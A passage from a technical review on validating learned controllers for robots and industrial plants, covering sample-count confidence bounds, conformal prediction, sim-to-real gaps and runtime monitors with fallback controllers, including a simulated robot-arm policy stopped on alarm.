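| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 138,149 |
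| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 13,815,504 |

Establishing a low failure rate takes many tests, but raising the confidence level adds relatively few. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) recommends a very high confidence level for this reason. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) explains that the confidence level describes the validation procedure, meaning that if engineers repeated the whole validation many times, the stated limit would hold in at least that share of the repetitions.

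Hardware tests are usually far shorter. Most research studies report success rates from some 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). At 95% confidence, 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 14%, and 40 show that it is below 7.3%.

A run of 1,000 time steps counts as one sample, because what happens at one step affects the next. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) counts runs this way and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the formula to records that contain failures. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support a 0.1% limit from 2,995 to about 4,740. The limit applies per run, so a machine that makes 100 runs a day could meet it and still break a constraint every ten days on average.

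The controller must not have learned from the test runs, and even with fresh runs, repeated testing can produce a clean record by chance. Suppose a controller fails in 0.1% of runs. The engineer sees a violation, makes a change that does not help, and repeats the test. Each attempt has a 5% chance of a clean record, so the engineer will more likely than not get one within 14 attempts. Dividing δ by the number of attempts corrects for this, and for 14 attempts it raises the requirement to about 5,630 clean runs per attempt.

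### Scenario methods and conformal prediction

Scenario methods apply the same reasoning to numbers that the engineer chooses from the data. For example, the engineer may record how far a robot strays from its predicted position in n random trials and take the largest value as the limit. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, state the general theorem. If the engineer fits d numbers to n samples by solving a convex optimisation problem, the chance that the result fails more often than ε is at most

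Σ C(n, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

For d = 1, this is the zero-failure formula. Each additional fitted number increases the required number of samples as much as one more observed failure would. For ε = 0.1% and 95% confidence, fitting two numbers takes about 4,740 samples, and fitting five takes about 9,150.

Conformal prediction sets an error band from the ranked errors of past runs. Suppose an engineer has recorded the largest tracking error in each of a robot's 19 runs, and the two highest are 8 cm and 12 cm. To allow a 10% chance that the next run's error exceeds the band, the engineer uses the 18th smallest error, since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, which gives a band of 8 cm. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It exceeds 8 cm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

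This 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded. The band built from the one set they have has about a 1 in 12 chance of covering fewer than 80% of future runs. The 90% is also an average over conditions. If one run in ten is in rain, the band could fail in every rainy run and still cover 90% of runs overall.

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply the method to a simulated vehicle that measures only its position and must estimate its velocity. With 500 calibration runs and a miss level of 5%, they use the 476th smallest error, 0.0742. The controller treats every obstacle as larger by this amount plus a small allowance for the time between samples. Jahanshahi and Chen state that the guarantee is an average over exchangeable runs (runs whose order carries no information) and does not apply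 to a particular state or path.

Ranking runs by their largest error also requires less data than bounding each time step separately. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers adding up the allowed miss rates of the separate time steps, as well as a more efficient bound for the whole series. If a total miss rate of 5% is split equally over 100 steps, each step is allowed 0.05%, and a finite band needs at least 1,999 runs, compared with at least 19 when whole runs are ranked.

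### A reactor controller with 150,000 test runs

In *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) validated a controller after designing it. They trained a small neural network to imitate a model predictive controller for a chemical reactor, which cut the time per decision from 193 milliseconds to about 0.06 milliseconds. The network receives only noisy measurements of a chemical's concentration and sets the temperature of the reactor's jacket. The reactor itself must stay between 310 and 400 kelvin, and the concentration between 0 and 8 kilomoles per cubic metre.

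For each simulated run, Xie and colleagues drew a random start and random measurement noise, then recorded two quantities. One was the largest amount by which the state exceeded any limit, which is negative if it stayed within them all. The other was the largest amount by which a learned Lyapunov function violated its required decrease, a condition for the reactor to settle near its target. They wanted 99.9999% confidence that each quantity would exceed its recorded maximum in at most one new run in 10,000. This required 145,087 runs, almost exactly what the zero-failure formula gives if δ is split equally between the two quantities.

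Across 150,000 runs, the maximum was −2.5 for the constraints and −0.00002 for the Lyapunov condition, so neither failed in any run. The same test would take nearly 700 years on a real reactor if each run had 80 half-hour steps, like those in the training data.

The result applies to one trained network, not to the training method. Xie and colleagues trained another network to imitate a controller that planned only one step ahead, and that network failed to stabilise the reactor from 691 of 2,000 starting states. The simulated reactor also follows the same equations as the model inside the original controller, so the one-in-10,000 limit holds for a reactor that matches those equations.

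### Where Lipschitz bounds return

Test runs without violations can put an upper limit on how often the constraints fail, but they cannot show that the constraints never fail. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that guaranteeing no violations requires a Lipschitz constant, L. The engineer covers the region with balls around the sampled states and requires a margin at each sample of at least L times the ball's radius. LoSBO makes the same inference from a tried setting to an untried one, and both inferences fail in the same way if L is too small.

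Conformal bands have a similar gap in time, because they hold only at the moments of measurement. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a limit on how fast the state can move. Suppose the band is 8 cm at measurements one second apart, and the robot's speed never exceeds 20 cm per second. Halfway between two measurements, the robot must be within 18 cm of both predicted positions.

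A speed limit is often easier to defend than a bound on model error, since a motor has a top speed and a fast sensor can take closely spaced readings. When the limit is unknown, Alvarez and colleagues estimate it from runs recorded at two sampling rates. If the highest speed is 1.5 metres per second at the low rate and 1.8 at the high rate, they add the difference of 0.3 to the higher figure and get 2.1. With many runs, they apply the conformal ranking to both quantities. The method assumes that any further increase missed at the high rate tends to be no larger than the difference between the two measurements. A very brief impact could violate this assumption.

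Jahanshahi and Chen also need a limit on how fast the estimation error grows between measurements, and they set it to 0.0146 per second. This appears to be too low for their own example, where the disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second on each axis. The effect is small because the error can grow by less than 0.01 in the 0.02 seconds between measurements. But the stated 95% depends on this limit, which the 500 calibration runs do not test.

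### Conditions that change after testing

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) examines a learned driving controller that appeared highly reliable under its training conditions, typically one road surface and one initial state. But only 16.9% of 1,152 trials in the CARLA driving simulator were acceptable when the test conditions were derived from the physical ways the manoeuvre can fail. To be acceptable, a trial had to complete the manoeuvre and leave the car recoverable when the controller handed back control.

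The paper's remedy is to test across such conditions from the start, identify which ones cause failures, and run real-vehicle tests only in the safe ones. If engineers know how the mix of conditions will change, they can also reweight old results. For example, if 5% of the test runs were on wet roads but 25% of deployed runs will be, each wet run counts five times and each dry run about 0.8 times. Because the weights are uneven, the reweighted results are only about as informative as roughly half as many runs would be without reweighting. Reweighting also can't show how the controller performs on icy roads if nobody tested it on ice.

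When the change is unknown, one option is to give recent data more weight. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) does this for a flying robot in changing wind by multiplying the weight of each past error by a constant factor whenever a newer error arrives. This limits how low the miss level can be set. If the factor is 0.99, all past errors together never weigh more than 99 times as much as the new one, so no amount of data can give a finite band for a miss level below 1%.

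### Controllers that keep learning

Test results apply only to the version of the controller that was tested. The simplest solution is to freeze the controller, as *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) does by fixing the policy and solver settings before drawing any test episodes. The controller can still learn between releases, but each release needs a new test. At ten minutes per run, 2,995 runs take about three weeks on one machine, so a controller updated daily would need 21 machines running around the clock.

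A new control rule may change how people and objects around the system behave, so data collected under the old rule can mislead. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed for a tube that would contain the pedestrian's path in 90% of runs, and collected 1,000 runs under each plan. Coverage fell to near zero when they kept the first calibration. When they recalibrated on the latest runs before each change of plan, coverage was still near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plans had stopped changing much.

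Their correction widens the tube by the largest effect the next plan could have on the pedestrian, and it kept coverage at the target. They calculate this effect from Lipschitz constants for the motion of both the car and the pedestrian, so the assumed bound is back. In the usual case, where the newly measured error q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ),

where κ combines those constants with a bound on how strongly the plan responds to the radius. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 metres. With κ = 0.2 it would have been 2.43, and an engineer who had underestimated κ would have had no warning from the formula. The quadcopter simulation does not show whether the correction was necessary, because every method avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute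 this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

Pan and colleagues' robot learns during flight and replaces its model about twice a second. Each time, the program discards the old calibration errors. This keeps the band relevant to the current model but leaves about 50 measurements before the next replacement, too few to support a miss rate below about 2%. In simulation, the target was only 60% coverage for each prediction, not for a whole flight. A missed prediction need not cause a collision, because the controller plans for the worst case within the band. The version of their theorem that avoids approximating the model error also assumes four Lipschitz constants.

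### Simulators that share the model's errors

More simulated runs of the reactor could not have revealed a mistake in the simulator's equations. To find such a mistake, engineers have to compare the simulator with hardware. *DeepInsight II* (2026) did so for two variants of a whole-body robot controller, using 25 matched motions with three hardware trials each. Tracking errors and their peaks were larger on the hardware, but accelerations were smaller, so a simulator can underestimate one quantity and overestimate another.

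Leaving out randomness can also hide failures. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, tested a controller designed with an allowance for the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. The allowance treated the simulator as deterministic. When they ran the controller 1,000 times from the same starting point with random effects included, the simulated robot collided in 44 runs. Their improved allowance again uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states between samples. They call this assumption unrestrictive because one can estimate the constants from data, but such estimates need their own assumptions.

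Akella and colleagues measured the gap between a simple model and a real robot by comparing one step of each at many random states and inputs and taking the largest difference. They then tested controllers in a simulator that adds a random disturbance of up to that size at every step. Controllers that passed also worked on wheeled robots and a four-legged robot without further tuning.

The measured gap supports weaker conclusions than these successes might suggest. If it holds for 99.9% of steps, up to 10% of 100-step runs could still exceed it at least once. Random disturbances also tend to cancel, whereas a real error such as a dragging wheel may push the same way at every step. Without feedback, 100 errors of 1 cm in one direction add up to a metre, but 100 random errors of up to 1 cm in either direction typically add up to about 6 cm.

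Badithela and colleagues instead correct the simulator's estimate. They run some trials both on hardware and in simulation, then add the average difference to the result of a much larger set of simulations. For example, if the success rate is 90% in the larger set, and 50 paired trials give 88% in simulation and 80% on hardware, the corrected estimate is 82%. The method reduced the number of hardware trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%. But it estimates average performance and is little help with rare failures. Even if the real and simulated robots both succeed in all 50 paired trials, the real one might still fail in up to 5.8% of the cases where the simulated one succeeds.

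### Failures too rare to count

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, so engineers often search for failures instead of waiting for them. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulations near the boundary between success and failure for a robot that picks up and places objects. According to the paper, the boundaries it finds are valid only for the simulated environment.

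*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compares random testing with a genetic algorithm, which creates new tests by altering and combining earlier ones that came close to failure. The researchers used each method to test two versions of a robot controller, in four series of 4,603 simulations. The genetic algorithm concentrated on failure-prone regions and found a failure rate about 1.8 percentage points higher for the version called v1. The researchers could not definitively attribute individual failures to the defect they were investigating, because other faults could cause the same failures.

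A search of this kind can refute a claim of safety, but the share of its runs that fail is not the failure rate in deployment. Importance sampling can estimate that rate if the engineer knows how common each condition is. Suppose strong gusts occur in one run in 10,000 in deployment. The engineer simulates 500 runs with gusts and 500 without, and 100 of the runs with gusts fail while all the calm runs succeed. The estimated failure rate in deployment is 0.2 × 0.0001, or one in 50,000. Ordinary testing would need about 50,000 runs to encounter one failure.

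Badithela and colleagues note that earlier work has used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy, but that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, which can bias the result. The estimate also assumes that the engineer has put the extra runs in the conditions where most failures occur. In the example, 500 runs in calm air without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate there is below 0.6%. That limit is about 300 times the estimate, so an unsuspected fault in calm weather could easily add more to the true failure rate than all the failures found in gusts.

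## Detecting a violated bound during operation

No practical amount of testing rules out every rare failure, so engineers also check the plant while it runs. A runtime monitor is a program that compares measurements with a stated condition and raises an alarm when they violate it. A fallback controller, usually simpler than the learning controller, then takes over. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and there are industry standards for it.

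### What a monitor can watch

Many monitors track how close the plant is to violating a constraint. Those in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) estimate the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. The estimate depends on a model of the plant, so it can be wrong whenever the model is. A monitor that only measures distance needs no model, but it gives no information about the bound. For example, L can be badly wrong while a car is still ten metres from a wall.

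Other monitors look for unusual inputs, such as camera images unlike any in the training data. Engineers calibrate the alarm threshold on past examples, and the monitor becomes less reliable as conditions move away from those examples. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proves that the chance of missing a fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV. Here δ is the miss rate the engineer aims for, n is the number of calibration examples, and TV measures how far conditions at the time of the fault differ from those in calibration. With δ = 0.05 and n = 99, the limit is 6% if conditions have not changed, but 26% if TV is 0.2. An unusual input does not always mean that a bound is wrong, since a strange image may have no effect on how the plant moves. The monitor can also miss a wrong bound when, for example, a worn motor changes how the plant moves without changing the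 images.

To test the bound, a monitor must compare the plant's motion with what the assumed model allows. The simplest such comparison is the pairwise test on Lipschitz bounds. A monitor can also check the certificate that engineers derived from the model. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) checks both the certificate and the constraint itself. A certificate can fail while the plant is still well inside its limits, which leaves time to react.

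### Could any allowed model have produced the trajectory?

Model invalidation is a check on whether any model within the stated bounds could have produced the observed trajectory. If none could, at least one of the bounds is wrong. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* does this for a plant whose equations nobody knows:

1. From earlier data, L and the noise limits, compute the highest and lowest next state that the plant could reach from each state.
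2. Record a new trajectory.
3. Search for true states and noise values, all within their limits, that fit the readings and keep every step between the two curves.
4. If no such values exist, declare the model invalid.

Suppose earlier data show that the state 1.0 leads to 0.9, and the assumed L is 2. From the state 1.1, the plant must then move to a state between 0.7 and 1.1. If every reading can be wrong by up to 0.02, the permitted range for the next reading widens to 0.58–1.22. A reading of 1.3 would contradict the assumptions, but 1.2 would not. Searching over a whole trajectory can reveal contradictions that don't appear in single pairs of readings, because each true state has to be both the result of one step and the start of the next.

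As with the pairwise test, an alarm does not show which assumption is wrong, and here the plant may also have changed since the engineer collected the earlier data.

How much the check can detect depends on those data. In the paper's simulation, the earlier data came from three vehicles steering towards their common centre, and the new trajectories came from vehicles steering away from it. With few data points, the check flagged none of 20 new trajectories. It flagged more as the data set grew towards 208 points. Using only the nearest data points made the check faster and cannot cause false alarms, but it let more wrong trajectories pass.

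If engineers can describe a fault in advance, they can calculate how soon the check must find it. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls a fault T-detectable if no sequence of T readings is compatible with both the healthy and the faulty model. Suppose model error moves a healthy robot by at most 1 cm per step, a fault moves it by at least 1.5 cm per step in one direction, and position readings can be wrong by 2 cm. The same readings can fit both cases only while the two possible positions are within 4 cm of each other. The faulty position minus the healthy one, measured in the fault's direction, starts at −4 cm or more and grows by at least 0.5 cm per step. It therefore exceeds 4 cm by step 17, and the fault must show by then. There is no such deadline for an unknown error in a place the plant has not reached.

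The method in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024) computes an interval that should contain the plant's state at every step and uses it to detect faulty sensors and actuators. It assumes the matrices in the plant's equations are known, so an error in them could also cause an alarm.

### Checks derived from a verified model

Engineers who have equations for the plant and a computer-checked proof that the model is safe can derive the monitor from the same model, using the method introduced in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016). The model describes both the controller's decisions and the plant's continuous motion. At run time, the monitor checks whether some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one.

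Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, give an example in which x grows at the rate x² + x. If x was 2 at the last measurement, a reading of 3 fits the model but a reading of 1.9 does not, because x can only grow from 2. Before deployment, ModelPlex reduces such a check to an arithmetic formula, with a proof that the plant is safe whenever the formula is true. The monitor then only has to evaluate the formula during operation.

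The proof also ensures that the monitor acts early enough. The monitor checks whether the gap is long enough for the car to stop from its current speed, rather than waiting until the car has reached its minimum distance.

ModelPlex can check a command before it reaches the motors and replace a bad one with a fallback, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the plant then stays safe. A wrong model of the physics is harder to deal with, because the monitor can detect it only from motion that has already happened. Their theorem for this case shows that the fallback would have kept the model safe if it had acted when the deviation began, but on a real plant it can act only after that point.

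Sensor error weakens the check. Suppose a vehicle's command should raise its speed by 2 metres per second over one second, and the assumed model error is at most 0.1. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.05, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.1, so the monitor has to accept any measured rise between 1.8 and 2.2. A true rise of 2.3 can read as 2.2, so an error three times the assumed bound can go undetected for one step. If the error persists, a comparison over several seconds will expose it.

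According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors guard an unverified controller, as the older Simplex monitors do, but they also come with proofs and check the whole model as well as the control decisions. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the compiled program and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. This closes much of the gap between proof and software, leaving the question of whether the physical environment matches the model.

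### A sequential test for a barrier certificate

A check with hard limits needs only one impossible reading to raise an alarm. If the plant is random, a single surprising step proves nothing, and the monitor has to accumulate evidence. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do this for a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

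- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

If all three hold, a plant that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, the state x is a single number that must stay between −1 and 1, and B is x². Starting at 0.2 gives B = 0.04, so the plant stays safe with probability at least 96%. From there, the next step can raise B to 0.147, although on average B falls to 0.037. A single rise in B is therefore normal, and the certificate can be tested only by checking how B changes on average.

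The first two conditions can be built into the function. The third depends on the real plant, and the monitor tests it as follows:

1. Start each run with evidence M = 1.
2. Before each step, choose a number λ using only past observations. It must lie between 0 and 1/B at the current state.
3. After the step, multiply M by 1 + λ × (the new value of B minus the old one).
4. Raise an alarm if M reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm in one run.

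The cap on λ keeps M from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected rise in B is zero or less, so the expected factor is at most 1 and M is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, someone who starts with one dollar and plays games with no expected profit has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars. This limit covers all steps together, so the chance of a false alarm stays at or below α even if M is checked after every step.

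With α = 0.05, the alarm comes when M reaches 20. For example, if B starts at 0.02 and rises by 5% per step while λ is always 1/B, each step multiplies M by 1.05. M is then 19.6 after 61 steps and 20.6 after 62, so the alarm comes at step 62, when B is 0.41. The certificate's original upper bound on the chance of reaching an unsafe state was 2%. Even if the certificate were valid from the alarm onward, that bound would now be 41%.

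If B never falls, it must grow twentyfold before the alarm. Because λ is at most 1/B, no factor in M can exceed the ratio of the new B to the old one, so M cannot exceed the ratio of the current B to its starting value. If B starts above 0.05, it will therefore pass 1 before the alarm, and above 1 the certificate guarantees nothing.

The simplest version of the monitor, which Cao and colleagues call Direct, always sets λ to 1/B, so M is the current B divided by its starting value. If B falls at first and then rises, the early fall cancels part of the later evidence. Their adaptive version sets λ to zero when B has recently been falling on balance and raises it when B has been rising steadily. M therefore keeps its value while B falls, and can grow by more than B has grown overall. To judge the recent trend, the adaptive version reduces the weight of older observations by 8% per step.

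### Results with valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues tested both versions on simulated plants for which they could prove whether the certificate was valid. For each plant, they drew 1,000 starting states and ran 1,000 simulations of 400 steps from each. The table shows the results with α = 5% and a constant threshold of 20.

| Plant | Certificate | Starting states with alarms in over 5% of runs: Direct | Adaptive | Alarm rate at the worst starting state: Direct | Adaptive |
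|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state variable | Valid | 0 | 0 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Oscillator | Valid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same oscillator, extra push from step 100 | Invalid | 18.1% | 82.1% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Oscillator with a neural network controller | Invalid | 24.0% | 79.0% | 69.4% | 96.3% |

The adaptive monitor detected the invalid certificates from many more starting states than the Direct monitor did. But Direct did better at the pushed oscillator's worst starting state, where it raised an alarm in every run. B started at about 0.001 there, so it had to reach only 0.02 to trigger Direct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the adaptive monitor does not always detect a problem earlier. Both monitors have the same false-alarm limit, and neither has a guaranteed detection rate. On the last plant, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, so a monitor that ran for only 100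 steps raised no alarms.

The threshold can also vary during a run. Lowering it from about 1,090 to 20 over the run suppresses alarms from brief early disturbances. For the pushed oscillator, this reduced the adaptive monitor's alarm rate at the worst starting state from 92.0% to 81.5%. Raising the threshold from about 7.4 to 20 instead detects problems sooner, but increases the limit on false alarms from 5% to 13.6%.

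An alarm can occur even when the plant is not about to become unsafe. The certificate for the pushed oscillator was wrong, and with the patient setting 47% of all runs ended in an alarm, yet the oscillator never left its safe set, even without intervention. By contrast, the plant with the neural network controller left its safe set in 42.9% of runs, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%.

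### Stopping a robot arm at the alarm

Cao and colleagues also monitored π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, which is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. In simulation, the policy opened a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The arm had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. They trained a barrier for each task on 20 normal runs, then introduced six faults. Four faults rotated the arm's commands, and one of these also had a dead zone that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force.

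They used α = 0.1 and the impatient setting. At an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints.

| 180 runs with faults | No intervention | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left the workspace | 83 (46.1%) | 19 (10.6%) |
| Task completed | 12 (6.7%) | 10 (5.6%) |

The monitor raised no alarm in 30 runs without faults. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a false-alarm rate below about 9.5%, which is more informative than the theorem's 27% limit for these settings. Both lost completions occurred under the weaker of the two forces, which never pushed the arm out of the workspace. Despite the stop, the arm left the workspace in 22.2% of runs with faults under the constant threshold and 36.1% under the patient setting. For this robot, tolerating more false alarms prevented many exits.

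Most of the exits that the stop failed to prevent were fast. On the drawer task with the stronger force, and on the bowl task with two of the rotations, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps. The controller ran at 20 steps per second, so the monitor had less than two seconds of data. When an alarm preceded an exit, it came a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, earlier.

The monitor also had better information than it would have on a real robot. Its barrier used 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their training method does not necessarily produce a valid certificate, so an alarm may reveal an error present from the start rather than a new fault.

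Cao and colleagues used three extra recorded runs per task and fault to estimate how the fault altered the arm's movements, and corrected the commands accordingly. The corrected policy completed 56.1% of the 180 runs with a fault, and the arm left the workspace in only one of them.

### Rechecking a learned bound in flight

Some controllers estimate their error bound from data, and a monitor can recheck the estimate as new data arrive. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues developed this idea for a quadrotor in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). They fitted a Gaussian process to the model error and took its 95% interval at each state as the bound. They then used reachability analysis to calculate a safety function V from the bound. V(x) is the largest margin to the constraints that any controller can guarantee to maintain from state x under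 the worst error within the bound. As in other reachability-based filters, a safe controller takes over only at the boundary of the safe set, where V reaches zero.

Recalculating V can take seconds or minutes, and in that time the quadrotor might enter a region where the bound is wrong. The monitor therefore updates the Gaussian process with each new measurement and computes the probability that the error at the current state is still within the old bound. If the probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over early, while V is still positive.

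Suppose the Gaussian process predicted an error of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². The 95% bound is then ±0.98 m/s². If new readings raise the predicted error to 0.6 m/s² but leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that the error is within the bound drops to 78%. If the threshold is 80%, the quadrotor retreats.

The retreat can work even if the bound is wrong in much of the state space. Fisac and colleagues prove that safety requires the bound to hold only along one level set of V, the set of all states where V has a particular value. For example, the states where the quadrotor can guarantee a margin of exactly 0.3 metres to the floor form a level set. It includes hovering at 0.3 metres and, if the worst-case braking acceleration is 2 m/s², descending at 1 metre per second at a height of 0.55 metres, because braking takes 0.25 metres.

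The quadrotor's state changes continuously, so V cannot fall from above 0.3 to below it without passing through 0.3. If the bound is correct at every state where V = 0.3, the safe controller can always stop V from falling further there. Errors in the bound where V is below 0.3 then do not matter, because the quadrotor never reaches those states. Errors where V is above 0.3 can at most let V fall to 0.3, where the controller can stop it.

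Nobody knows which level set has a correct bound, so Fisac and colleagues propose calculating the probability that the bound holds along at least one level between zero and the current V. This requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once. For their flights, they checked the probability at the current state alone, which takes less computation but gives only a local guarantee. Both probabilities assume that the Gaussian process is a suitable model of the error, so they can be wrong for the same reasons as the original bound.

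### Three quadrotor experiments

In the first experiment, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained policy, a fixed error bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no online check. It fell immediately, and the safe controller stopped its fall just above the floor. After about 40 seconds of repeated interventions, the policy had learned to climb, and after 60 seconds the quadrotor roughly followed its target path. It never crashed, which shows that the safe controller works when its bound is adequate.

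The second experiment tested a poor estimate of the bound. After 10 seconds of flight, the system replaced the ±1.5 bound with one learned from the little data it had, and the new safe set was too large. The monitor soon measured errors near the edge of the new bound and triggered the safe controller several times, which kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A third estimate, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size, and after that the monitor triggered no more interventions.

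In their third experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, a disturbance not in the model. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the discrepancy as it descended and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

Fisac and colleagues call the result strong evidence that the local check works beyond its theoretical guarantee. The demonstration is persuasive, but it compares only one flight with the check and one without. The fan's arrangement also helped, because the airflow grew stronger towards the floor. The quadrotor therefore met a mild version of the disturbance before the dangerous one, which would not happen with a wall.

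Their theory makes the same requirement explicit. If the error is currently inside the bound by a margin m, it is certain to stay inside for a time of at least

m / ((L_d + L_D) · C),

where L_d is the Lipschitz constant of the error, L_D describes how fast the bound itself varies between states, and C is the highest speed at which the state can change. With m = 0.5, L_d = L_D = 1 and C = 5, this is 0.05 seconds. If L_d is really 4, it is 0.02 seconds. The warning time therefore depends on another Lipschitz constant that nobody has measured.

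### Detection delay and time to violation

An alarm is useful only if the fallback controller still has time to act. Suppose an unmodelled force accelerates a vehicle from rest towards a wall at 0.5 m/s², and the fallback can slow it at 1 m/s² despite that force. If the monitor takes one second to detect the force, the vehicle moves 0.25 metres before detection and another 0.125 metres before it stops. Doubling the detection time to two seconds quadruples the total distance, from 0.375 to 1.5 metres.

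Designers have to build this distance into the safe set beforehand, and they can calculate it only by assuming a limit on the unmodelled force. Monitoring therefore still requires a bound, but it lets the controller use a tight bound in normal operation, provided that a looser one holds from the moment the tight one fails until the fallback has taken effect.

The required reaction time changes with the situation. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) considers a vehicle that must keep a safe distance, and defines levels of risk for it. At the lowest level, the monitor can misjudge the risk for two cycles before the vehicle gets too close. One level up, it can misjudge the risk for one cycle, and at the next level it has to be right every time. If the monitor samples too slowly, it can miss a change of level. The sampling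 interval also has to be short enough for every speed and acceleration the vehicle may encounter.

Reducing false alarms generally lengthens the detection delay. Cao and colleagues' test limits the chance of a false alarm to α in each run, so 1,000 runs with a valid certificate could produce 50 false alarms on average at α = 0.05. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 runs below 5%, the engineer could divide α by 1,000. The threshold then rises from 20 to 20,000, and evidence that grows by 5% per step takes 203 steps to reach it instead of 62. At 20 steps per second, the delay grows from about three seconds to ten.

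Another approach is to measure the monitor's own performance. According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), Kaczmarek earlier modeled the monitor as an imperfect sensor with known rates of missed and false alarms and a known distribution of delays, and derived a limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. Engineers can measure these rates only for faults they know how to create, which excludes errors nobody has thought of.

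### What a monitor can miss

A monitor collects evidence about the bound only where the plant operates. A controller may run for a year without an alarm because the plant has stayed in a region where the bound holds, and then learn a faster manoeuvre that takes the plant outside that region. This is a particular problem for SafeOpt and LoSBO, which try settings at the edge of the estimated safe set.

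Slow changes can also escape detection. If wear makes the evidence in Cao and colleagues' test grow by 0.5% per step, the evidence reaches only 7.4 after 400 steps, below the 20 needed for an alarm. The next run starts at 1, so the monitor might never raise an alarm even though the certificate is wrong in every run. An engineer could carry evidence over between runs, but they leave this to future work. A learning controller may also absorb the change into its model, so that each new measurement agrees with the latest estimate. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process to reduce the influence of old data, but the engineer then has to assume how fast the plant can change.

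Old data can make model invalidation reject a correct bound. If the plant has changed, a reading from last year and one from today can contradict each other even though L is correct for the plant on both days. The alarm is still useful, but the right response is to discard the old data rather than raise L.

A faulty sensor can hide an error completely. Suppose a quadrotor's height sensor always reads 10 centimetres too high. The measured changes in height are still correct, so the motion fits the model while the quadrotor flies 10 centimetres closer to the floor than its constraint allows. In the worst case, an attacker who controls the measurements can make a safe and an unsafe trajectory produce identical readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* constructs such a pair, and no monitor that uses only those readings can tell the two trajectories apart. A monitor can distinguish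 them if it also uses a separate sensor that the fault or attacker does not affect.

A monitor can also miss what happens between two measurements. Cao and colleagues note that a continuously moving plant might leave its safe set and return before the next sample.

### When the fallback relies on the same model

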